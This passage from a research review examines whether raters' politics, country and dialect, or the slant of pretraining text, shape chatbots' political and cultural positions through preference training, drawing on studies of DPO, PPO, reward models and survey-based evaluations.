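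### How far the partisan experiment applies to real chatbots

Simulated users did all the rating, which is the largest difference from real training. Those from the same party never disagreed, although real liberals often disagree about the same answer. They also compared the best candidate answer with the worst, by their party's standards, so nearly every record carried a strong political signal. Törnberg and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in commercial systems.

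The 90/10 mix is also extreme. In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose Claude, and Republicans were more likely to choose Grok. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid for accurate answers. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two chatbots, gaps of this size would split each chatbot's users by party about 55/45 and 60/40, respectively.

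Milder sorting might still matter if it built up over time. The researchers simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which then moved towards its own users' opinions. Small differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Pooling the feedback stopped this growth. The main simulation set users' concern for political fit near the top of the range the researchers considered plausible, and other plausible settings produced no growth.

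The test is also limited because it used the same surveys to supply the feedback and to measure political direction, and because choosing an option in a survey is not the same as answering a user's question. Still, it shows that changing the political mix of feedback can, by itself, push copies of the same model in different political directions.

### Training on real liberals' and conservatives' ratings

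Ali and colleagues found modest differences between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of answers about gender, and also trained models on those ratings. They took equal numbers of ratings from each side and built pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher rating for emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train a "liberal" and a "conservative" version of each of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each version's answers were emotionally aware.

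The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the difference in toxicity was not.

Emotional awareness here means correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account. A chatbot could do this while arguing for or against abortion, so the result shows that raters' politics can affect a chatbot's manner, but not whether they affect its political positions. The focus on gender also makes the result hard to generalise to other subjects.

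The direction of the difference is a little surprising, because conservatives had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness. One possible reason is that people who approve of most answers give a model fewer clear contrasts to learn from, but Ali and colleagues did not test this.

The seven models also all learned from the same survey's ratings, so their agreement guards against a quirk of one model but not against a quirk of the people who took part. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also be biased about what counts as emotionally aware. It agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if its errors favoured the style that liberals like, the versions trained on liberals' ratings would score too well.

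### Combining raters who disagree

When several raters judge the same answers and disagree, a company can record the majority's choice. This is simple, but it magnifies the majority's lead before the penalty has any effect. Suppose five raters, drawn at random from the 70/30 panel in the opening example, judge each pair, and the company records only the winner. The left-leaning answer then wins 76% of the time instead of 65%. With an even panel, it wins 59% of the time instead of 55%. A penalty weight of 1 would reproduce these inflated figures, and a lower weight would magnify them further.

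Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in their ratings of toxicity. The table shows how much training on each version of the data changed the toxicity of the models' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority view | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
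| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. The amount of data could explain some of the pattern, because keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many as keeping one per answer, and raters were unanimous on only about one answer in seven. But it can't explain why averaging worked much better than majority voting, since both leave one label per answer. An average distinguishes an answer that two raters found slightly toxic from one that they found extremely toxic, a difference that a majority vote can lose.

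This comparison did not test politics, and a better result on toxicity does not necessarily mean a fairer one there. Keeping every rating preserves the size of a majority, but standard training with a low penalty weight can still magnify it.

None of these methods helps if most raters lean the same way, because there is then little disagreement to preserve. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested how DPO handles such shared biases. In one experiment, 60 simulated raters had built-in preferences about the kind of name that signed an answer. The starting model used each group of names equally often, so any imbalance after training had to come from the preference data. In another experiment, real raters shared preferences about length and formatting. DPO picked up the shared bias in every setting. A modified version of DPO removed most of it, but the developer first has to know which bias to look for. The study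 did not test political lean, which is harder to define and measure than length.

### Why ordinary preference data may carry little politics

Every pair in the opening example offered a political choice. Bhatia and colleagues examined how often pairs in real preference data do the same. They call the difference in position between the chosen and rejected answers the "value gap".

To measure it, they had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or take no side on a topic. The value gap is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

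$$\text{value gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{k}\big(s_k(\text{chosen}) - s_k(\text{rejected})\big)^2}$$

Here $k$ runs over support, neutral and oppose, and $s_k$ is the probability of each. If one answer certainly supports immigration and the other certainly opposes it, the gap is about 1.41. If one has an 80% chance of supporting it and a 20% chance of being neutral, and the other has chances of 70% and 30%, the gap is about 0.14.

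Bhatia and colleagues measured the gap in HH-RLHF and in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI ratings. They looked only at records on 11 subjects, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Even on these subjects, the gap was very small in most pairs. The chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone or style, so raters who disagreed about immigration would have had little chance to show it.

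The researchers then trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on both datasets, using three methods: DPO; PPO, a common method that relies on a separate reward model; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They asked the models 550 questions on the 11 subjects. The models largely kept the positions they had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

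For comparison, they built a dataset with a large value gap by having a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer always won in one version of the dataset and always lost in the other. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the average probability that an answer took the supporting side. The figures for the constructed data come from a small Llama 3 model, and those for UltraFeedback appear to as well.

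| Topic and method | UltraFeedback | Constructed data, supporting answer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | +11 | 0 |
| Immigration, DPO | +2 | +53 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +18 | +15 |
| Climate action, PPO | +20 | +5 |
| Climate action, DPO | +1 | +44 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +27 | +24 |
| Abortion, PPO | +5 | −1 |
| Abortion, DPO | +7 | +84 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +11 | +43 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. Ordinary data barely increased support for any of the three, but data with a large value gap increased it greatly. When the opposing answers always won, DPO also raised opposition to immigration by 46 points and to abortion by 90.

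The other two methods fit this pattern less well. SimPO increased support for immigration and climate action about as much with ordinary data as with the constructed data, and PPO increased it more with ordinary data. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from ordinary data as minimal, but one of them, on climate action, was 27 points.

When UltraFeedback was used with PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the change was from neutral answers to supporting ones. Support is the more common position on these topics on the American left. With DPO, opposition to immigration and to climate action rose by 10 points each, more than support did. An AI model supplied the ratings, so human raters' politics can't have directly caused these changes. A more likely explanation is that the training discouraged evasive answers. The starting model had learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 that contained many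 refusals, and its share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases. If the preference data rewarded answers that engaged with the question, the model may have expressed a leaning it already had.

### Why the training method matters

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect on the constructed data to the penalty, which ties the chatbot to the starting model. When they increased the penalty weight, the model's positions moved less, as the formula predicts. But the weight alone can't explain why PPO moved the positions less than DPO did, because PPO's weight was 0.05 and DPO's was 0.1. All else being equal, the lower weight should have let PPO move them further.

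The learning rate may explain more. DPO's was 20 times that of PPO or SimPO, because the researchers followed the usual recommendations for each method. Törnberg and colleagues found that a threefold difference in the learning rate, together with a second pass through the data, turned a barely visible effect into a large one. So the comparison partly reflects the learning rate chosen for each method.

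PPO can also change a model's positions. In a model first fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, PPO training on the constructed data raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and opposition to progressive economic policies by 54. However, the appendix prints exactly the same numbers for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is presumably a mistake.

The role of $\beta$ in DPO is also less simple in practice than in the opening example. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ led to less movement, the reverse of what the ideal formula predicts. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. In DPO, $\beta$ also scales each adjustment, so a model with a small $\beta$ may move more slowly and stop well short of that end point. A developer therefore can't predict from $\beta$ alone how strongly raters' politics will affect a chatbot.

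### What the mix of raters can do

The political mix of raters can change a chatbot's positions if the candidate answers take different positions and the training is strong enough. In the experiment with partisan audiences, changing the mix was enough to make copies of the same model take different positions, sometimes even on subjects that the feedback did not cover. A modest majority could in principle have a large effect, because training with a low penalty weight makes the model favor the majority's preferred answers by far more than the majority's share of the votes.

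The evidence from standard preference data is much weaker. Bhatia and colleagues trained on such data but did not vary the raters. Ali and colleagues varied the raters but measured emotional awareness. Törnberg and colleagues measured political answers but simulated the raters. None of the three studies shows that replacing liberal raters with conservative ones in a standard dataset would change a chatbot's political positions. The small value gap in HH-RLHF suggests that the direct effect there would be small. Companies' private datasets may contain more pairs of responses that differ politically, in which case the choice of raters would matter more.

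## Country, language and dialect

Raters in Nairobi, Manila and Chicago probably differ more in their values than liberals and conservatives in one country do, so if raters pass their values on to chatbots, the effect should be easier to see by comparing countries. Companies send much of their rating work outside the West, yet chatbots tend to give Western answers to international opinion surveys. This seems to be good evidence against the idea that chatbots get their values from raters, though its strength depends on how reliable the surveys are and who does the rating.

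### Comparing chatbots with national surveys

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The similarity between model $m$ and country $c$ over $n$ questions is:

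$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(q),\, P_c(q)\big)\Big)$$

Here $P_m(q)$ and $P_c(q)$ are the model's and the country's answers to question $q$. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) is 0 when they match exactly and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap at all.

One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If all the other respondents chose democracy, the model's similarity score on this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia, so it is closer to Americans but not very close to either group.

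Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

The result could equally come from the model's raters, who were mainly North Americans, or from its pretraining text, which was mostly in English. Durmus and colleagues also tried different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This is evidence against the rater explanation, but it comes from one model and they published no figures.

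*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. The map's axes are the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales that Zhang and colleagues used. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan.

All five models leaned towards self-expression, including GPT-3, which Tao and colleagues say OpenAI developed without RLHF. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3, and they suggest that human feedback may have caused this. If so, the raters' nationalities don't explain the shift towards secular values, because the largest groups among InstructGPT's surveyed raters came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, both very religious countries.

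When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person from Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordanians' answers fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland increased the distance from Finns' answers from 0.20 to 2.43. The model could evidently imitate Jordanian answers to these ten questions, so a lack of information about Jordan can't fully explain why its default answers were so different.

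### How stable the comparisons are

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions in different formats. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

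Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

They also had little success in getting models to answer as people from a particular country. With one set of instructions, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other, and with optimised instructions they were still almost twice as far. Tao and colleagues' success with Jordan may therefore not extend beyond their ten questions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models portrayed different countries very similarly, with scores near the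 middle of almost every scale.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test by Tao and colleagues with 12 models, including Chinese ones and one built for Arabic speakers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half. Their exact positions were much less stable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

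For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad divided the noise (variation between repeated runs and between wordings) by the spread between models. The noise exceeded the spread in 42% of cases. But the ratio would be high if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, because the spread would then be tiny. The figure is a good reason not to call one model more Finnish than another, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the models lean the same way.

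### What each training stage changed

Most of these studies tested only finished models, but *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared versions of the same models before and after tuning. It covered four chatbots built on two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human ratings. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, were trained on ratings from GPT-4.

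The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English. The model had to guess the secret word from one player's clues. The base models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, with little difference between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points supervised fine-tuning added to the accuracy of two models built on Mistral.

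| Fine-tuned model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat (later Starling) | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Preference optimisation then changed little, although it significantly improved Zephyr's score on American English. So the gap between dialects appeared mainly when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any ratings were used. Fine-tuning may have revealed a gap that already existed, since the base models played the game too badly for a difference to show.

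The language of the example answers mattered too. About 13% of the answers used to train Tülu were not in English, mostly by accident, and the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose example answers were 99.9% English, got worse at a question-answering task in six of the nine.

To test the models' opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions. The base version of Llama 2 gave answers that agreed with Nigerians' 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans', but Llama 2 Chat's answers agreed with Americans' 3.5 points more. The gap in favour of the United States also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to China. It did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia.

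The three chatbots trained on AI ratings showed similar trends, so a shift towards American opinion doesn't require human raters. Llama 2 Chat's raters may still have contributed to its shift, but Ryan and colleagues couldn't check because Meta had not released the version from before preference optimisation. Part of the change may also be an artefact, because base models tend to spread their probabilities more evenly over the options, which makes them resemble countries where opinion is divided.

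In their last test, which bears on the choice of prompts, Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But training the chatbot with this reward model hardly changed its ranking of countries from that of the Mistral base model.

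They suggest that the training prompts contained no such questions, so the reward model's ratings of countries never affected the chatbot. If they are right, a reward model can have a strong national bias that does little harm until the prompts involve it. But they did not test this by changing the prompts, and Törnberg and colleagues found that feedback on some political subjects could affect answers on others.

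### African American Language in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models treat mainstream American English differently from African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language, following grammar and spelling rules that speakers had checked.

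The reward models' accuracy in picking out the chosen answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points in the rewritten version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that gave a PIN higher in the rewritten version.

All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training a chatbot with them would push it to answer users of that dialect in mainstream English.

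But odd text may partly explain the models' preferences. One rewritten answer has "uploat" for "upload", and speakers rated text produced by the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from social media. On these, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. This test is also inconclusive, because the texts had no prompts and were unlike normal training data.

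Mire and colleagues think the loss of accuracy may come partly from the scarcity of African American Language in preference data. Raters' attitudes could also contribute, since Sap and colleagues found that conservatives tended to rate posts in this dialect as more toxic. But Mire and colleagues did not vary the raters, and reward models could also have picked up a preference for mainstream English from pretraining.

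### Raters in Kenya and the Philippines

Chatbots' values seem not to match the countries their raters come from, but there is a mismatch only if raters outside the West supply a large share of the preference data. That is hard to establish because much of the AI work in non-Western countries does not involve comparing candidate answers. For example, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a Kenyan man who spent eight hours a day labelling pornographic videos and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots.

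Job advertisements are a poor guide too. In GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, two journalists report finding 144 distinct jobs in 5,770 postings from Mindrift, a company that recruits people worldwide to improve chatbots' answers. Most of the workers they describe had waited months for a first task.

Still, InstructGPT's raters show that the mismatch can be real, and there are several possible reasons for it.

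Companies screen the raters they hire, so the raters aren't a cross-section of their country. One advertisement from Scale AI offered people in the Philippines up to $8 an hour to rate AI-written text. Applicants needed advanced English and had to be studying at, or have graduated from, a selective university. Such people may think more like graduates elsewhere than like the average Filipino in a national survey, though the advertisement isn't evidence of their actual views.

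Raters may choose the answers they think users would want instead of the ones they prefer themselves. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies raters, says the data will be used to align the model with "the expectations of users". A conscientious rater in Manila who pictures an American user might pick the answer an American would want. The sample is only slight evidence of this, because it doesn't say who the users are, and real projects may give different instructions.

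Raters can express their culture only if the prompts and answers they judge give them an opportunity. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label 5.6 million pieces of data for cultural content, such as festivals, social norms or national politics. The model found such content in 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample, but in only 12% of the prompts in a large fine-tuning dataset and 18% of those in UltraFeedback. The figure was 50% in PRISM, whose creators asked people to discuss values and controversies.

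The drop in cultural content after pretraining is probably exaggerated. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. People also often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The difference between UltraFeedback and PRISM is more informative because both figures cover prompts. Even when a prompt raises a cultural matter, the candidate answers may differ little in the values they express, as Zhang and colleagues found.

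Starling ranks countries much as its base model does, which suggests that some cultural preferences survive later training. But the base models that Ryan and colleagues tested were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, so pretraining can't easily explain the whole Western lean.

Nguyen and Ahmad raise a further objection to this explanation. Qwen models, which were trained on a lot of Chinese text, still fell in the self-expression half of the map. The Arabic model AceGPT did not move towards Arab countries, even in a rough estimate that filled in its missing answer. But AceGPT's developers added its Arabic training after the original pretraining, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English.

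### Could raters affect a chatbot's vocabulary?

Raters might affect a chatbot's wording even if they don't change its values. Some commentators have suggested that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because these are more common in the English of African raters. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to compare pairs of scientific abstracts. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that Meta's Llama uses much more often after tuning than before. Participants chose that abstract 52.4% of the time.

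Preference optimisation could turn such a small majority into a habit, just as it can magnify a narrow political majority.

The evidence for the majority itself is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though they came from only about 213 people judging 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for this, but tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not statistically significant. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found a slight preference in the opposite direction, perhaps because people had become wary of "delve". Neither result shows that raters' dialect matters. To test that, researchers would need to give the same pairs to people in Britain or the United States.

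### Training on preferences from several countries

Newer projects collect preferences in several countries and train models on them. *PALMs* (2026) uses the Community Alignment data to train a separate model for each of five countries. The training sets range from about 92,000 preference pairs for France to 193,000 for India. The researchers translated all non-English records into English so that differences between the models would not come from language.

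This is close to a direct test of whether raters' countries matter, but each record also includes a description of a person and a written rationale for the choice. A French and an Indian model could differ because of this text as well as the raters' choices.

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 Arab countries in English and Arabic. A professional language company checked and refined the data. Training and test material were separated by country and cultural topic before paraphrases were produced, so a model can't pass the test just by remembering a reworded training example. However, the project concerns cultural behaviour rather than opinion, so a model could learn how Moroccans receive guests without moving closer to Moroccan views on divorce.

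## Slant present before people rate the answers

If the pretraining text or the example answers lean left, a chatbot could have a slant whatever its raters' political views. This is more plausible because the value gap in ordinary preference data is small, and ratings that have little to do with political positions would leave an existing lean in place.

### Political content in the training text

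Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers study the few models whose developers publish it. In the 2026 version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues sampled the pretraining text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their pretraining collections don't overlap. For OLMo 3, they also examined the example answers and the preference data.

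Two mid-sized AI models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan wording (such as "death tax" for the estate tax), the policies a document supports, and what it emphasises or leaves out. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left or right. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used. Most of the neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

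| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
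| Preference data | preference optimisation, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, and by much more in the later stages, although those stages contain less politics overall.

The classifier's errors could move these ratios either way. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. But neutral documents made up 39% of those articles and well over 90% of the training documents, so mislabelling even a small share of them could inflate the left-leaning count. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. A second test used documents from Dolma but included no neutral ones, so it can't show how often the classifier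 makes this mistake.

Ceron and colleagues also checked which news sites the political documents came from. In Dolma 3, about 85% of the documents from sites with a known leaning came from left-leaning outlets. However, the list of sites had 74 outlets on the left and only 20 on the right.

Safety training may explain part of the high ratio (6.28) in the example answers. Common topics among the political documents in OLMo 3's later data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect", along with "request" and "assistant". These documents look like answers that decline or soften an offensive request. If the classifier counted polite refusals to mock a minority as left-leaning, they would have raised the ratio. Nobody has tested this, but a reader could check it by looking at the documents.

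The 4.46 for the preference data is based on how many documents lean each way, so it doesn't show whether the chosen answer in a pair leans further left than the rejected one. For many of OLMo 3's pairs, no human chose between the answers, because the developers paired a large model's answer with a small model's.

### Matching the text to the models' positions

To see whether the models' positions follow the text, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. With $s$ supporting documents and $o$ opposing ones, the text's position on a policy is:

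$$\frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59 on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). On restricting immigration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, a score of −0.09.

The researchers then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with many rewordings, and collected 2,160 answers per statement. The models' positions on the eight policies correlated strongly with those of their training text, at 0.88 on average. OLMo 3's positions already matched its main pretraining text before supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.92 for the base model; the figure after fine-tuning was 0.96. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, which is not statistically significant.

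A correlation over only eight policies isn't strong evidence that the slant comes from pretraining. Even for Falcon 2, whose correlation was 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. Four are classed as left-wing (more welfare, for example) and four as right-wing (restricting immigration, for example). A dataset and a model that both lean left will score mostly positive on the left-wing policies and mostly negative on the right-wing ones, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Suppose the dataset scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on the left-wing policies and the model scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with the same numbers made negative for the right-wing ones. The two sets of scores are uncorrelated within each group, yet their correlation over all eight policies is 0.8. The result may therefore reflect little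 more than a shared left-wing lean.

The correlation also can't show which text matters. The political positions in the four pretraining collections are so similar (their average correlation with one another is 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Text and models might also resemble each other because both resemble public opinion, which favors environmental protection. Ceron and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. Showing that would require training the same model several times on different political mixtures of text.

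### Why base models are hard to test

If pretraining produces the slant, base models should already have it. Older studies mostly found that they did not. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the OpinionQA survey questions and compared nine models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score is 1 when a model spreads its answers over the options exactly as a group does. The table gives the scores for the four base models and one model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

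| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.792 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

All four base models are closest to moderates. Three are very slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals, and davinci is equally close to both, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they lean right. The tuned model is clearly closer to liberals. On most questions, it also gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. One such option was approval of Joe Biden, on which no group of real Democrats would be so nearly unanimous.

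The tuned OpenAI models most resembled liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this partly fits OpenAI's published description of InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young people with degrees. This is some of the best early evidence that raters influence models, though the researchers caution that they didn't know who had rated the models they tested. InstructGPT's raters also wrote its example answers, so a resemblance to them could come from either the ratings or the examples.

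Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and five base models. The chatbots scored left of centre on most questionnaires. The base models scored near the centre, but so did a fake model that picked its answers at random, and on most tests the two were hard to tell apart.

Base models answer questions unreliably, which weakens all of these results. In Rozado's study, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Even replies that seemed valid were hard to interpret. The software that matched replies to questionnaire options agreed with Rozado's own reading for 93% of the chatbots' replies but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive.

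Santurkar and colleagues avoided invalid replies by looking only at the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaling them to add up to 1. This always gives a result, even if the model was unlikely to choose any of those letters. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next words for models without instruction tuning. If the permitted answers have a combined probability of 2%, the model's measured opinion is based only on that 2%. A model that splits it almost evenly between the answers will look most like whichever group is most divided, which would help explain why base models seem moderate.

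Ceron and colleagues had trouble with invalid answers too, especially from Pythia. But noise threatens their main result less, because random answers pull every position towards zero, while a correlation depends on the pattern of the positions, not their size. OLMo 3's base model could have a weak but consistent lean that a questionnaire would miss. That would fit Rozado's 2025 report, in which base models scored near the centre on questionnaires but slightly to the left in text they wrote freely.

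Another way around the problem is to show the base model some answered survey questions first, so that it has a pattern to continue. *Leveraging In-Context Learning* used this approach to compare Llama 3.1 and OLMo models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions tested, but it reversed the lean on a few, such as the one about stay-at-home parenting for two sizes of Llama. This suggests that many political leanings are already present in the base model, but that later training can reverse some of them.

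The best evidence that later training adds slant concerns countries rather than political parties. *It's the humans, not the data* gave seven base models and their chatbot versions short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China as a base model, but as a chatbot it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region.

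Six of the seven base models put at least 99% of their probability on "A" or "B", so the usual complaint about invalid answers doesn't apply here. But a model that always picked "A" would also appear neutral once the researchers averaged over both orders. The researchers call six of the base models "near-neutral", which is generous for some of them, since the least favourable had odds of about 2 to 1 against China. They acknowledge that base models may hold biases that their test doesn't bring out. The study compares models before and after all later training, so the "humans" in its title could be raters, the writers of example answers, or the staff who chose the data.

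### How reward models keep their base model's values

A slant from pretraining could also reach the chatbot through the reward model. Christian and colleagues tested this with ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier case, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

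The researchers sorted words with a psychological scheme that separates agency (individual goals and ability) from communion (relationships with others). On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency.

To find out where the difference came from, they compared the probabilities that the underlying language models themselves gave to words. With $p$ for a word's probability in Gemma and $q$ for its probability in Llama, they ranked the words by:

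$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever use, and the second is positive when Llama gives the word a higher probability than the other model does. Of about 85,500 words and word fragments, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" came second to last, above a formatting mark. That ranking used instruction-tuned models, but the researchers found the same split between agency and communion words in the versions with pretraining only.

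They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. Using more data reduced it, and with about 100,000 preference pairs most of it was gone, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs also kept a large gap, though that team used a method meant to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

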